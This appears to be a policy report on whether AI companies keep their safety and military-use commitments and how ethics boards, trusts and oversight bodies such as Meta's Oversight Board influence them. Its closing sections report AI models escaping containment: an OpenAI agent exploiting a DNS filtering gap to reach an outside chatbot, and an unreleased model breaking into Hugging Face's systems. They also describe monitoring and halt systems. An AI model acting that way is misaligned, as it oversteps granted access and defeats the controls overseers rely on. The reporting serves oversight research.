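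In place of the old promise, an appendix to Anthropic's policy contains commitments that apply when the company can be confident that relevant rivals are following the same recommendations. Anthropic also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for carrying on. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, request an external review of those reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, but neither power lets the trust stop a release.

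Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result. It has also promised to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. Companies rarely make promises about how they will revise their goals.

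Since February, Anthropic's restraint has depended on its own judgment. According to Axios, the company said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In November, however, it delayed a release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the chief executive might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 1.3 times in six weeks, so the delay is a real sacrifice. It also shows that a company can hold back a model without a rule that forces it to. But outsiders cannot tell what "satisfied" requires, and delaying a release does not stop a company from training a stronger model or using the delayed one internally.

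### Google DeepMind's conditional framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The company promised less from the start. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model below the danger level. The February revision added that some protections help society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later.

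Google's framework already allowed the company to depart from its commitments, so Google had less to take back. People who relied on the framework knew roughly what to expect, but they had few firm commitments to count on. The September revision was stricter than the previous version in one respect, because it added a danger level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework five months earlier. Both companies were watching the same technology, so at least one of these changes was probably based more on opinion than on evidence.

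### Military use

A safety threshold slows a company down, while a limit on military use loses it a customer, who may ask the company to remove the limit.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted those words that day without mentioning the military in its change log entry, but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The Intercept noticed the deletion two days later. OpenAI then explained that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software. The old wording was already easy to remember, so only the second reason explains the change. It may be a good reason, because the old ban would have covered a harmless tool for an army hospital, but OpenAI could have exempted defensive and medical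 work and kept the rest of the ban. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Google's pledge lasted longer and cost more. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage, the company promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, though it at least announced the change openly. In a public post, two executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Google now promises human oversight and respect for international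 law instead. This replaces a rule with a standard, and the people who apply the standard are the ones who sell to the customer.

In the same week that it gave up its promise to pause, Anthropic kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Its contract with the Pentagon, held since July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused, saying that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

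Pentagon officials said that they had no interest in either use, that existing law already governed both, and that a private supplier should not decide how an elected government conducts its defence. The last point is a serious one for anyone who worries about unelected ethics boards. Anthropic answered that it could, like any supplier, decline to sell a product for a purpose it considered unsafe.

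Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars contractors from using a supplier's products in their Pentagon work. Officials had usually reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits. Critics objected that the agreement allowed all lawful uses, and OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance a few days later.

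Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026 because the government had used two statutes. It told the court in California that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March the judge there, Rita Lin, suspended the president's order and the designation before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism of the government. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case, and set a hearing for May. After those rulings, other agencies could use Claude, but Anthropic remained shut out of new Pentagon contracts.

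The collective-action argument that Anthropic used to justify dropping its promise to pause would also have justified giving in to the Pentagon, which could buy a model elsewhere and promptly did. Anthropic may have thought that taking part in surveillance would be wrong whatever its rivals sold. It may also have mattered that the military limits were clearer. Everyone could see what they required and when Anthropic would be breaking them, but Anthropic said it could no longer tell with confidence when a model had crossed a threshold.

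### Who could change the text

| Episode | Who could change or waive the rule | Public notice of the change | Standing body | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new framework, 2025 | Chief executive; directors could reverse | Two months, without the text | Internal advisory group reviews changes | Criticism |
| OpenAI and Astra, 2026 | The same | No change before release | Announcements name none | Delays and extra computing |
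| Anthropic drops its pause, 2026 | Directors | None | Policy required consultation with the trust | Criticism and lost trust |
| OpenAI's military ban, 2024 | Management | None | None named | Criticism; later gained contracts |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Management | None | None named | Criticism; keeping it had cost a bid |
| Anthropic's military limits, 2026 | Management, by agreeing to new terms | No change | None named | Pentagon business and the designation |

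No company in these episodes needed an outsider's consent to change its text. OpenAI's advisory group comes closest to a standing body with a regular role in amendments, but the company's leaders appoint its members, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". By the time of Astra, the status of the team that supplied the group's evidence was also unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company had disbanded the team in July.

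Where companies did keep a costly rule, employees seem to have done much of the enforcing. Google made its pledge because staff protested, and Freedman expected OpenAI to lose researchers if it did not slow down. Employees enforce rules best when they can recognise a breach, which favours short, specific rules. This enforcement weakens if the people who care most have already left.

The law has begun to give companies a little more reason to keep their rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The explanation can come after the change, so nobody gets time to object beforehand. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary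 ones. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also addresses legal thresholds in separate compliance documents. A company may therefore be able to loosen its voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators can enforce.

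## What happened to corporate AI ethics boards and councils

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic loosened their safety thresholds or military limits without needing anyone else's consent. But several technology companies have given a standing group a say in difficult decisions. Each group's influence depended on who appointed its members, what they could decide, what the company had to show them, and whether they could publish their views. The best evidence of that influence comes from cases where a group and its company disagreed.

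### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. Its job was to advise on the AI principles that Google had adopted after its staff protested against military work. Google closed the council nine days later, before it had met.

Most of the anger was about one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, critics objected to her views on the environment, immigration and LGBTQ people, and nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal. Google dissolved the whole council instead of removing her.

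Google had some reason to appoint a conservative, because people of every political view use its products. Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics at the research institute Data & Society, thought Google had put "viewpoint diversity" ahead of transgender people, who are among the people most exposed to automated systems' mistakes. Google could not easily answer this criticism because it had never explained how it chose the members. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, added that Google had not told the members who else would serve.

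Other experts thought the council would have achieved little even with different members. Google planned only four meetings a year and gave the council no power to reject projects. The philosopher Evan Selinger said academics and technology employees had told him that the AI principles were flexible enough for Google to keep all its plans for growth. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University doubted that any ethics board could do much, because no one serves on one full-time, and she preferred to strengthen a company's opponents.

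The council never gave any advice, so Google never had to accept or reject it. Its collapse is good evidence that staff can bring down a body whose members they find unacceptable, but it provides very little evidence of how companies treat advice they dislike.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board for about four years. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided its staff. In 2019 the board led Axon to keep face recognition off its body cameras. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support legislation on number-plate readers. The board also published reports, including one that called for industry-wide regulation of number-plate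 readers after Axon had announced that it would sell them, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot, called Project ION. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), in *Axon’s Project ION*, describe how the board spent more than a year on the idea:

1. It chose the use it found most persuasive, which was confronting an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that position often use a gun.
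2. It wrote safeguards for a small trial. They banned lethal and autonomous weapons, required a supervisor to unlock the Taser before each use, and required a public report afterwards. An operator could not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
3. In May 2022 it voted on whether the trial should go ahead if Axon adopted every safeguard. Eight members voted against and four in favour.

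The four pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. They thought a trial in a few cities, with lawmakers' approval, could show whether the drone would save lives.

Most of the eight doubted that police would follow the safeguards. Police departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers almost never pay damages themselves. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, some of them badly run. In Florida alone, police agencies employed an average of just under 1,100 previously fired officers in any given year. The board had written detailed rules, but most of its members then judged that the rules would not work in practice, and better drafting would not have answered their objection.

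On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after its ethics board's vote, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. It had told the board only shortly beforehand. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required. Smith defended the announcement in an interview and said he was pressing ahead (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). On 6 June nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

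Accounts differ on the size of Axon's board. Schuett and colleagues say it had eleven members, while Government Fleet reported thirteen in *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Friedman and colleagues, who served on the board, say it had twelve, which matches the eight-to-four vote.

The board had advised against a small police trial of drones. It had never evaluated their use in schools, because Axon had not asked it to. The members who resigned accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had done before. They left partly because Axon had broken its promise to consult them, and partly because they thought the plan for schools was dangerous. It relied on constant surveillance of schools, which the board had warned against for years.

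The project continued after the pause. By January 2023 Smith was trying to win public support for armed drones. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing to sell. The resignations may not be the only reason for the slow progress. Axon had suggested cutting openings in school doors so that the drones could get through, and Tasers often fail against body armour, which many mass shooters wear.

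Axon's later advisers have less independence. In September 2022 the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

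The board's advice on face recognition lasted about three years longer than the board. In December 2025, the Daily Herald reported that Axon had begun testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. Friedman objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny, while Smith called the trial "early-stage field research". Face recognition had become much more accurate since 2019, which was a reason to reconsider the advice. But the board no longer existed, so Axon had to decide for itself whether the facts had changed enough to depart from it.

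### Committees inside Microsoft and DeepMind

Two committees of employees have attracted much less attention. Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee advises the company's leaders. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft research director who helped lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's work. In other cases, he said, Microsoft made the sale but wrote limits into the contract, for example on face recognition.

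If Horvitz was right, Aether affected Microsoft's business more than most advisory bodies affect the companies they advise. But he did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check how much money was involved or whether Microsoft had other reasons to turn them down. Microsoft later created an Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company and reviews sensitive uses, so some of the work that had begun as advice on individual cases became standard procedure.

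DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee consisted of senior staff who reviewed research projects and collaborations. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Its predictions help people design medicines, but DeepMind also had to consider whether they could help someone design a toxin. It consulted more than 30 outside experts, and in July 2021 it released AlphaFold's code and a free database of predictions.

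AlphaFold shows that a review committee can help a company release something as well as hold it back. It is weaker evidence about the committee's independence, because DeepMind's scientists and leaders also wanted to share the system. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how the committee would have fared if it had opposed a launch that the company's leaders badly wanted. Google DeepMind has since given similar work to a Responsibility and Safety Council, which senior employees also run.

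### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had far more legal power than any of these groups. In 2023 it controlled the company, chose its own members, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

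An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board can judge dangerous technology, but it does show that full legal power may not be enough for a board to uphold a decision. OpenAI's board could not uphold its own because the company would have been worth little without its staff.

The directors had also been short of information. Helen Toner, one of those who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The board's statement gave no example of what Altman had concealed, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not check. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares. Staff pressure had helped push Google out of military AI in 2018, but in 2023 it overturned the decision of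 the board that was supposed to keep OpenAI to its mission.

OpenAI's present arrangement gives a smaller body a more specific power. When the company restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. A release must therefore satisfy the written framework and, if the committee intervenes, the committee as well, which is the stricter way to combine written rules with a standing body.

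OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well the company governs itself because it has to disclose so little. She added that many of the foundation's directors sit on the board of the commercial company, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

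The committee's biggest public test so far was OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026. The announcements named no standing body, so the committee may have demanded the pause, approved it, or only heard about it from management.

### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic gave an outside body power over who sits on its board. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form does not make directors accountable to the general public. The company therefore created a trust and gave it a special class of shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust has room for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and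 elect their successors, although the founders helped choose the first group.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, its founders gained the power to choose directors alongside the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, while a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. On a board of seven, the trust therefore chooses four directors and the founders in effect choose three.

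That majority is a single seat, so the trust loses a vote if one of its four directors sides with the other three. A vacancy can also remove the majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the offering, when one of the trust's seats was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

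Choosing directors is also an indirect way to stop a dangerous release. The trustees would have to learn of the danger and persuade the directors to act, or replace them with people who would. The directors would then have to overrule management. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but that power may not cover model releases.

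The trust has given the board a little more capacity to look at safety. Anthropic's directors have a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. However, the trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on that committee.

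The founders may not need to win a vote among the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated the board by threatening to walk out, and a similar group at Anthropic could defeat the trust by voting. This protects the company if the five trustees make a bad mistake, but it also gives the final decision to people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's success. The trust agreement was not public when loops described it in October, so outsiders could not check exactly what it would take to dissolve the trust.

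Much therefore depends on the trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would become a trustee, Shah emphasised his experience in law, governance and international affairs. That experience would help in a dispute with a government but may not help the trustees spot a weak safety test.

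The trust has not publicly opposed any of Anthropic's decisions. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause, a change its policy required it to consult the trust about first. Outsiders cannot tell from the new policy whether the trustees supported the change, argued against it, or won something in return.

### The cases side by side

| Body | Who appoints | What it may decide | What it must see | What it publishes | What happened when it disagreed |
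|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Advice only | No known duty | Nothing before it closed | Google closed it before it gave advice |
| Axon's ethics board, to 2022 | Axon founded it | Advice only | Plans, before major decisions and announcements | Reports on several products | Axon followed some advice, bypassed the board on drones, and paused after resignations |
| Microsoft's Aether | Microsoft | Advice only | Terms not public | Little about its cases | Microsoft gave up sales, according to Horvitz |
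| DeepMind's review committee | DeepMind | Reviewed projects; final authority unclear | Projects under review | Little about its cases | No public example |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Its own directors | Could dismiss the chief executive | Directors had broad rights, but missed major news | One short statement | Altman returned in four days |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | Can halt a release | Safety tests for major releases | Little about its cases | No public example |
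| Anthropic's trust | Trustees elect successors | Elects most directors | Terms of the trust agreement not public | Little about its advice | No public example |

The table covers only publicly described bodies, and its last column is the least reliable. Three of the seven have no known disagreement to examine. The account of Aether's success comes from someone who helped run it. Only Axon's board left a detailed record of what it advised, why, and what the company did next.

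### What the public record leaves out

The press reports when a board collapses, but usually not when a manager drops a project after a committee objects, or ignores the objection. This makes it very hard to estimate how often such bodies work.

Suppose companies and their ethics boards have 100 serious disagreements. In one scenario, the companies quietly give way to the board in 60, quietly ignore it in 30, and provoke public resignations in 10. In another, they quietly give way in 10, quietly ignore the board in 80, and again provoke public resignations in 10. Boards change the outcome six times as often in the first scenario, but newspaper readers would see the same ten failures in both.

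A committee's minutes would not show all of its influence. An engineer who expects the committee to refuse a project may never propose it, or a manager who expects a refusal may describe the project so blandly that the committee never looks at it closely.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the company's technology. Google has never published a list of the board's members or an account of its decisions. Because the board did not end in a public quarrel, people seldom count it among the failures, but they cannot tell whether it prevented serious harm or hardly met.

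Secrecy agreements make the record even more selective. Axon's board members had signed agreements not to reveal unannounced products. Friedman and colleagues could write about the Taser drone because Axon had disclosed it in press releases, public statements and patent filings. Axon had also agreed that the board would publish a report on its decision. If the company had changed its mind and kept the project secret, the members would have been much less free to explain why they had left.

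Publishing reports may make an ethics board more influential, or may only make its influence easier to see. Axon's board seems influential partly because it published reports, which let outsiders compare its advice with the company's products. An equally influential committee that published nothing would look inactive to them.

Companies could easily fix part of the problem. Each could report annually how many proposals its committee reviewed, how many it approved, changed or refused, and how often executives overruled it. These figures would reveal few trade secrets. However, they would not cover projects that nobody proposed, and a company could inflate the count of refusals by submitting ideas it never meant to pursue.

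### Which features went with influence

The bodies with a visible effect usually got involved early. Axon's board advised against face recognition before Axon had put it on its cameras, and DeepMind's committee was involved before the company had decided how to release AlphaFold. A plan is easier to change before anyone has spent much money on it or announced it to investors. But that may also mean early advice succeeds mostly when following it requires little sacrifice, which is not when a company most needs a board.

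A clear promise to consult the board also seems to have helped. Axon could defend its right to reject advice, but it had much more trouble defending an announcement that bypassed the board. The nine members disliked the drone for different reasons, but they could all point to the same broken promise. That promise was a fixed rule, and it gave the board protection that its advisory votes did not. Google's council had no publicly known commitment of this kind.

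Legal power mattered less than one might expect. OpenAI's board had the most, but its attempt to dismiss the chief executive in 2023 failed within four days. Microsoft's Aether committee could only advise, yet it may have cost the company sales. The power to halt a single release could be more durable than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because staff are less likely to threaten to leave over a delay. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt releases, but there is no public case of it doing so against management's wishes.

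These cases also show no clear link between who appointed a board's members and how effective the board was. Axon created the board that later opposed it. OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues, but this did not make them better able to enforce their decision. Independent appointment may still be valuable for the hardest decisions, but these cases do not show that it is.

All of this is weak evidence, because there are only seven bodies and five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. Suppose that three of the seven bodies had real influence, and that each feature was present in three bodies. A given feature would match the three influential bodies by chance once in 35 times. If the five features were unrelated, the chance that at least one would match is about one in seven. In reality the features tend to occur together, and it is unclear which bodies had real influence. The companies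 also differ a great deal, since a supplier of police weapons faces different customers and rivals from a developer of frontier models.

Comparing two moments in the history of one board avoids some of these difficulties. In May 2022, Axon's ethics board voted against a cautious trial of the Taser drone, and within three weeks the company announced a much bolder plan. Four days after that, nine board members resigned and the company paused the plan. The company, the board and the basic technology were the same both times, so the threat to Axon's reputation probably influenced the company more than the vote did. But public criticism of the plan was also growing over those four days, so Axon might have paused it without the resignations.

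## Whether a body can see enough and decide in time

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering one drone. AI developers can seldom wait that long, and a body that decides faster may lack the facts it needs. The best public record of how quickly an outside body can work comes from Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases about the company's social media content decisions in October 2020.

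### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board hears appeals from people whose posts Meta has removed and from people who want Meta to remove someone else's post. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to each recommendation within 60 days, but it may reject it.

In its annual report for 2022, the board counted nearly 1.3 million appeals and 12 decisions. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and decided more than 50 cases, or roughly one for every 8,000 appeals. It decided more cases partly by issuing "summary decisions", short rulings on cases where Meta admitted its mistake after the board asked about the post.

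The board overturned Meta's original decision in about 90 per cent of its 2023 cases. That figure is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong, because the board looks for doubtful decisions and issues summary decisions only where Meta has admitted a mistake. If Meta made 1,000 decisions and got 50 wrong, it would be right 95 per cent of the time, but a board that picked ten suspicious ones could easily overturn nine.

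A standard case is supposed to take 90 days from when the board announces it. For urgent cases, the board set itself a limit of 48 hours to 30 days. It issued its first expedited decisions in December 2023, on two posts about the Israel-Hamas war, 12 days after announcing the cases. Its two best-known rulings on AI and faked images took longer than 90 days.

One concerned a video of President Biden, which a Facebook user posted in May 2023. Somebody had edited it so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter's chest repeatedly. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had never said. This video was made with ordinary editing software and changed what Biden appeared to do, so the board agreed in February 2024, after 118 days, that the rule allowed it. It also called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling faked material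 more widely. Meta announced new labels two months later and introduced them in May, a year after the post.

The other ruling, in July 2024, took 100 days and dealt with AI-made nude images of two female public figures, one Indian and one American. The board decided that both images should come down. Meta had already removed the American one. A user had complained about the Indian one, but the complaint closed automatically because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, and Meta removed the image only when the board chose the case.

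Meta's Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations by late 2025, and by the board's count Meta had carried out or reported progress on about three-quarters of them. "Reported progress" is a generous category, and some recommendations burden Meta far more than others. Still, this is a much better record than any AI developer's board can show.

The board had far less influence over the biggest change to Meta's rules. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. The board said the same day that it looked forward to understanding the changes in greater detail, which suggests that Meta had not asked it to examine them first. Fifteen weeks later, it wrote that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board could recommend changes to the new rules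 but could not reverse them.

A content tribunal therefore shows that a company will let outsiders make the final decision on individual cases for years, at least when very little is at stake in each one. Meta does not have to delay a product because one video stays up. A ruling that held back a frontier model for six months would cost its developer far more, so Meta's compliance on single posts is poor evidence of what an AI developer would do.

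Mistakes are also easier to correct on social media than in model releases. The board can still restore a post after 100 days, though its author has lost something by then. If a tribunal finds a model dangerous 100 days after a company publishes its weights, copies will already be all over the world. A body that judges releases therefore has to decide before they happen, and 118 days is slightly longer than METR's latest doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete.

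### Stopping a training run

Some decisions come up long before release. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described how it controls a model from training onwards, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the stages in detail:

1. During research, the model trains and works in isolation from the internet. OpenAI does not yet trust a model's own good behaviour at this stage, so it relies on the isolation and on monitoring everything its frontier models do.
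2. OpenAI's staff then use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model slips past safety restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. It also installs the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that the public version will have.
3. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and automated attacks, and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

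An OpenAI model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves from one stage to the next. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, may check these decisions, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The review before staff use is fairly new. In September, Lehane (2026) described it in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* as a step OpenAI had introduced for Astra.

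Reviews at the gates cannot deal with a danger that appears during a training run. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent was practising research questions in an environment that was supposed to offer only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

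OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, and later dated this pause from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after the company had disclosed other incidents. OpenAI's own report, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026), says that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" on the wider pause. The two dates are compatible if OpenAI stopped only that run on Sunday 20 September, in which case it took up to five days to extend the halt to the other work.

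Neither OpenAI's report nor the press accounts name the person or committee that made the September decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it followed that process in September.

The written criteria also lacked detail. Eleven days before the escape, Lehane had explained that the framework required OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. That is a standard rather than a rule. On 28 September, with the pause still in effect, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI had not finished writing that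 requirement.

OpenAI did have something more specific to go on, though, in its safety case, the written argument for why the run was safe. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false. This probably made the decision easier, because staff did not have to agree on how dangerous the model was to see that the grounds for an earlier approval no longer held. OpenAI also said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the repaired system in further tests. A company can write down assumptions and restart conditions like these before a run, even when it cannot predict its next model's abilities.

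OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, it works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to include an off switch. If the control system goes down, the models stop. Some delay remains because the computers store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again.

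| Decision | When the clock starts | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board on the Biden video | It announces the case | 118 days |
| OpenAI on whether Astra had reached the Critical level | It says it cannot rule this out | 25 days |
| Oversight Board's first expedited cases | It announces the cases | 12 days |
| OpenAI stops the run of 20 September | A person acknowledges the alert | About 2.5 hours |
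| OpenAI's new halt system | Somebody gives the order | Up to 35 seconds |

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the order. In September, the alert and acknowledgement alone took up to 18 minutes. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. At an invented rate of one action per agent per minute, that many agents would take fewer than 6,000 actions in 35 seconds, 180,000 in 18 minutes and 1.5 million in two and a half hours. Even a committee always on call could not read a briefing in 35 seconds.

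OpenAI decides its response in advance. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now automatically stops the job and calls the security staff. A fixed rule suits this case because stopping by mistake only wastes some computing time, while continuing by mistake could let a model into somebody else's network. Once the run has stopped, a body can take a week to decide whether to restart it without adding to the danger, though the company will be impatient. One sensible division would let any engineer on duty stop a run but require a committee's agreement to resume it.

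### What the deciders can see

A body with plenty of time can still be badly informed, even if it has secure funding and binding powers. The Oversight Board had both when it considered Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021. It asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Facebook also told the board that its special review programme for prominent users affected a small number of decisions. The board learned the programme's scale from the Wall Street Journal, which reported from leaked documents that it had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

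In an AI company, the managers may not know the facts either. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A duty to inform a committee would not have helped, because the managers had nothing to report until the damage was under way. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models above a certain capability, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

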